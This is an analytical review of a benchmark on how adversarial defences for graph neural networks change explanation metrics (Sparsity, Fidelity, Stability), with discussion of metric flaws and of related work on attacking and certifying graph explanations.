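| Purchase, three layers | 0.574 | 0.235–0.241 | 0.925 | 0.843–0.856 |

Lukyanov and colleagues conclude that all the defences improved the scores, most likely because they act like regularisation. Later work has repeated a milder version of this conclusion. For example, *ATEX-CF* (2026) cites the benchmark as showing that most defences improve interpretability, with trade-offs that depend on the architecture.

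Three-layer networks on purchase graphs are an exception in the same results. Every defence lowered their Fidelity instead of raising it, from 0.925 to between 0.843 and 0.856. The standard deviations are about 0.1, so this drop could be noise.

It is also odd that defences as different as deleting edges, rounding features and training on softened probabilities had such similar effects. On citation graphs, each shrank the masks to between a tenth and a seventieth of their original size. A common regularising effect might explain this, as might an unintended difference in how the experiment treated defended and undefended networks.

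In a smaller experiment with SubgraphX, on Cora only, Sparsity was also lower with a defence (between 0.382 and 0.519) than without one (0.801). This comparison may be uneven, though. SubgraphX gave an average Sparsity of 0.462 for two-layer networks, 0.862 for three-layer networks and 0.506 overall, so only about a ninth of the results can have come from three-layer networks. If those networks were all undefended, which would fit the figures, some of the apparent improvement comes from the defended networks having fewer layers.

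### Problems with Sparsity and Fidelity

The sigmoid never returns exactly zero, so the share of non-zero entries depends on which entries the explainer removes at the end. Unlike the Gini index, this share does not measure how concentrated the remaining values are. The explanations also may not have been subgraphs in the full sense, because Lukyanov and colleagues list GNNExplainer's edge mask as switched off, which would leave only a mask over node features. Yet they interpret some results in terms of important edges, for instance when discussing why the Jaccard defence made Sparsity more variable.

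The formula for Fidelity is

Fidelity = average of |f(masked graph) − f(full graph)|

Under the formula Lukyanov and colleagues give, a perfect explanation would leave the output unchanged and score 0, but they treat higher scores as better. By that formula, the defended citation networks would have almost the worst possible explanations.

They probably calculated instead the share of nodes whose predicted class stays the same when the network is given only the masked graph. An earlier paper by the same group, *Is AI interpretability safe* (Sazonov, Lukyanov and colleagues, 2024), supports this reading. It gives the same formula and reports scores such as 0.97 ± 0.03, 0.90 ± 0.09 and 0.80 ± 0.16. To two decimals, the ± values match p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome when a share p of nodes keep their class. Every Fidelity score in that paper also matches a multiple of one thirtieth,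 so a difference of 0.03 may represent a single node.

Even in this form, a high score may have little to do with the explanation. A network that put every node in the same class would score 1 with an empty mask, because its prediction would stay the same even if everything were removed. Lukyanov and colleagues report no accuracy figures, with or without an attack, so some defended networks could have come close to this. With SubgraphX, Fidelity was 1.000 in every setting, including the undefended one, so it can't be used to compare the networks.

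Masking also creates graphs unlike any in the training data. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a set of molecules in which a nitro group makes a molecule likely to cause mutations. The correct explanation has only two edges and is much smaller than a whole molecule, so a network may misclassify it on its own. Grey patches cause the same problem in deletion tests on images.

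Zheng and colleagues tested a standard fidelity score, the fall in the predicted class's probability when only the explanation remains. They damaged the known explanations of graphs by removing correct edges and adding wrong ones, then measured the rank correlation between the score and the amount of damage. A perfect score would have a correlation of 1. For GCNs on four datasets, the correlations were −0.276, −0.210, 0.457 and 0.819.

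Their alternative keeps the explanation and a random 90% of the other edges, so that the graph still looks fairly normal. For GCNs, its correlations were between 0.990 and 1.000. It failed for a GIN on one dataset, as did all the other fidelity scores they tried. Neither version accounts for the explanation's size, and an explanation that contains the whole graph gets a perfect score. Lukyanov and colleagues' undefended networks should therefore have benefited from their larger masks, but on the citation graphs they had lower Fidelity than the defended networks, whose masks were tiny. This suggests that the two kinds of network reacted differently to masking, regardless of the quality of the explanations.

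### Stability and the size of the mask

Stability has a different bias, because it does not adjust for the size of the mask. Suppose a mask has 100 entries of 0.5, and noise moves ten of them to new positions. The distance between the two masks is 2.24, although 90% of the explanation is intact. If a mask has only four such entries and noise moves all of them, the distance is 1.41, which is a better score even though the explanation changed completely.

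This could account for some of the reported gains. In two-layer networks on citation graphs, adversarial training made the masks about 35 times smaller. If each remaining entry moved as much as before, the distance would shrink by the square root of 35, from 1.504 to about 0.255, which is close to the measured 0.257. On purchase graphs, the same calculation gives 1.49, but the measured distance was 0.622, so the masks there may really have become steadier. Dividing the distance by the length of the mask would show whether they did.

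Lukyanov and colleagues single out adversarial training as harmful to Stability and suggest that it creates a very complex decision boundary. Their own results contradict this:

| Explainer and networks | Undefended | Adversarial training | Best defence | Autoencoder cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer, citation, two layers | 1.504 | 0.257 | 0.160 | 0.304 |
| GNNExplainer, citation, three layers | 1.607 | 0.229 | 0.120 | 0.271 |
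| GNNExplainer, purchase, two layers | 2.227 | 0.622 | 0.458 | 1.014 |
| GNNExplainer, purchase, three layers | 2.436 | 0.713 | 0.482 | 0.991 |
| SubgraphX, Cora | 3.340 | 2.068 | 1.553 | 2.450 |

The adversarially trained networks had better Stability than the undefended ones in every case. Among the defences, adversarial training ranked sixth out of seven on the citation graphs, third and second on the purchase graphs, and fifth with SubgraphX. Autoencoder cleaning always ranked last.

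The architecture mattered about as much as the choice of defence. Two-layer networks on purchase graphs had an average Stability of 0.481 with SAGE and 1.469 with GIN, across the defended and undefended versions. Lukyanov and colleagues point out that GIN is sensitive to the shape of a neighbourhood, which can change greatly when even one node is removed.

None of the four scores shows whether a defence changed which features or edges the explanation contains. If the explanation changed from papers A and B to papers C and D, all four scores could stay the same. Lukyanov and colleagues did not measure the overlap between the masks of defended and undefended networks, or between those of undefended networks trained with different seeds.

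### Different results from the same group

A year earlier, Sazonov and colleagues used the same datasets and scores, also with GNNExplainer, but tested only three defences on a two-layer GCN. Their undefended networks had very sparse masks, with Sparsity of 0.04 on Cora and 0.03 on CiteSeer and PubMed. In the later study, the undefended average on these graphs was 0.347, about ten times as high.

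The difference seems more likely to come from the explainer's settings than from the later study's additional architectures. The later study's two-layer GCN had an average Sparsity of 0.055 on citation graphs across the defended and undefended versions, almost the same as the average for all four two-layer architectures. The earlier study, however, included edges in the explainer's mask, and much of the large gain in sparsity may depend on that setting.

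The effect on Stability also varied greatly between datasets in the earlier study, as the table shows. Lower numbers are better.

| Dataset | Undefended | Jaccard defence | Adversarial training | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.90 | 1.88 |
| CiteSeer | 0.75 | 0.68 | 2.38 | 2.39 |
| PubMed | 2.04 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Photo | 1.37 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Computers | 1.31 | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.16 |

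Adversarial training made the explanations about three times less stable on CiteSeer and nine times more stable on PubMed. Sazonov and colleagues found both changes statistically significant. They conclude that defences improve explanations more often than they harm them. The later claim about adversarial training and Stability may have come from the CiteSeer result.

Adversarial training and GNNGuard gave almost identical results. Their Stability never differed by more than 0.02, and their Fidelity and Sparsity were the same on all five datasets. This is hard to explain if the defences caused the changes, since adversarial training uses altered features and GNNGuard reweights messages between nodes. Perhaps neither had much effect on unattacked graphs, and the defended networks differed from the undefended one for some other reason, such as the random seed. Repeating the training with several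 seeds would test this.

The same paper roughly tests whether GNNExplainer's masks are faithful. Sazonov and colleagues altered the features that GNNExplainer marked as important, up to 5% of all features, and counted how often the prediction changed. They compared this with altering features at random. On CiteSeer, altering the marked features changed the prediction for 71% of nodes, compared with 46% for random changes. On Cora the rates were 57% and 56%, and on PubMed random changes succeeded more often, at 68% against 45%. The random attack may have altered more features, because the other attack stopped when it ran out of marked ones. Even so, the masks do not seem to have reliably shown what the networks used. If that is generally the case, stable or sparse masks would be of little value.

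The group has since combined its tests in GNN-AID, an open-source toolkit with ten explainers, twelve attacks and nine defences. In *Framework GNN-AID Graph Neural Network Analysis, Interpretation and Defense*, Lukianov, Drobyshevskiy and colleagues mention reduced fidelity under defence as an example of a trade-off that researchers could study with the toolkit, but they give no new measurements. The example matches the three-layer results on purchase graphs but not the other three comparisons. Because the toolkit includes attacks, it would at least make it easier to report robust accuracy next to the explanation scores.

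### Whether graph defences provide robustness

Robust accuracy matters here because a change in explanations shows the effects of robustness only if the defence worked. Many graph defences work poorly against an attacker who knows about them. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022) tested seven popular defences, including GNNGuard and the Jaccard defence, with attacks adapted to each one. Most were at best marginally more robust than an undefended network. The paper that introduced *GNNGuard* (2020) had reported that it beat existing defences by a large margin. Earlier tests gave overly optimistic results because almost none adapted the attack to the defence.

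Mujkanovic and colleagues did not test adversarial training, but there are reasons to doubt that the version Lukyanov and colleagues used made networks robust. Its attacks changed each feature by at most 0.01, which is very little when a feature is either 0 or 1, such as one that records whether a word occurs in a paper. The attacks also left edges unchanged, so they did not train the network directly against adding or deleting edges. Two of the other defences, distillation and quantisation, can mask gradients without providing much robustness on images. The benchmark therefore shows how explanation scores change after applying a procedure called a defence, but it remains open whether the resulting networks were robust.

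### Attacks on graph explanations

Lukyanov and colleagues measured Stability with random noise, which is also a mild test. In *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) searched for changes to a graph's edges that alter the explanation while the network's prediction stays correct. Their attacker knows the explainer's loss and the edges it highlights, but not its internal details. They barred the attacker from deleting the highlighted edges, which would be a trivial attack, and required the altered graph to have nearly the same distribution of connections per node as the original.

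Changing only two edges could replace 70% of the edges in an explanation. The same changes replaced 50% of the edges in explanations from a different type of explainer. Li and colleagues describe how a malicious user of a social network could exploit this by connecting to a few ordinary users. The graph neural network would still flag the malicious user, but the explainer would give those connections as the reason, casting suspicion on the ordinary users.

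*Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (Li, Geisler and colleagues, 2024) studied a stronger attacker with full knowledge of the network and the explainer. The attack, GXAttack, assigns a probability to each possible edge change, adjusts these probabilities using gradients, and then samples the actual changes from them. It targeted PGExplainer, which also produces a mask over edges. The study used artificial graphs with known correct explanations and measured accuracy as the number of edges both correct and highlighted, divided by the number that were either.

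On one set of graphs with about 300 nodes, GXAttack changed 5.6 edges on average and reduced explanation accuracy from 0.641 to 0.375. The predicted class changed for only 0.2% of nodes. Yet the cosine similarity between the masks before and after the attack was 0.975, which made the explanations look very stable. Random edge changes lowered the similarity further, to 0.945, but left explanation accuracy almost unchanged at 0.638.

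Similarity between masks is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation is still correct, because correctness can depend on a few edges while the similarity score covers the whole mask. The benchmark's Stability and Consistency scores have the same problem. Both compare masks with each other rather than with a correct explanation, so a defence could improve both scores and leave the explanation wrong.

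GXAttack was also less successful on nodes that the network classified with at least 90% confidence. The explanations of those nodes were already less accurate, so the attack had less accuracy to reduce, and high confidence left little room to shift the probabilities. A defence that changes a network's confidence could therefore make its explanations look more or less vulnerable for reasons unrelated to their quality.

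Hahnemann and colleagues found that, on images, ordinary adversarial training protected Grad-CAM maps from explanation attacks. There seems to be no comparable test for graph networks. Researchers have instead tried to protect graph explanations directly. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) introduces XGNNCert, which divides a graph into several subgraphs and combines their results by voting. A changed edge can affect only a limited number of subgraphs, so XGNNCert can calculate how many changes the explanation is certain to withstand. In a test where the attacker changed two edges outside the explanation, XGNNCert preserved more of the explanation than V-InfoR, an earlier defence without such a guarantee.
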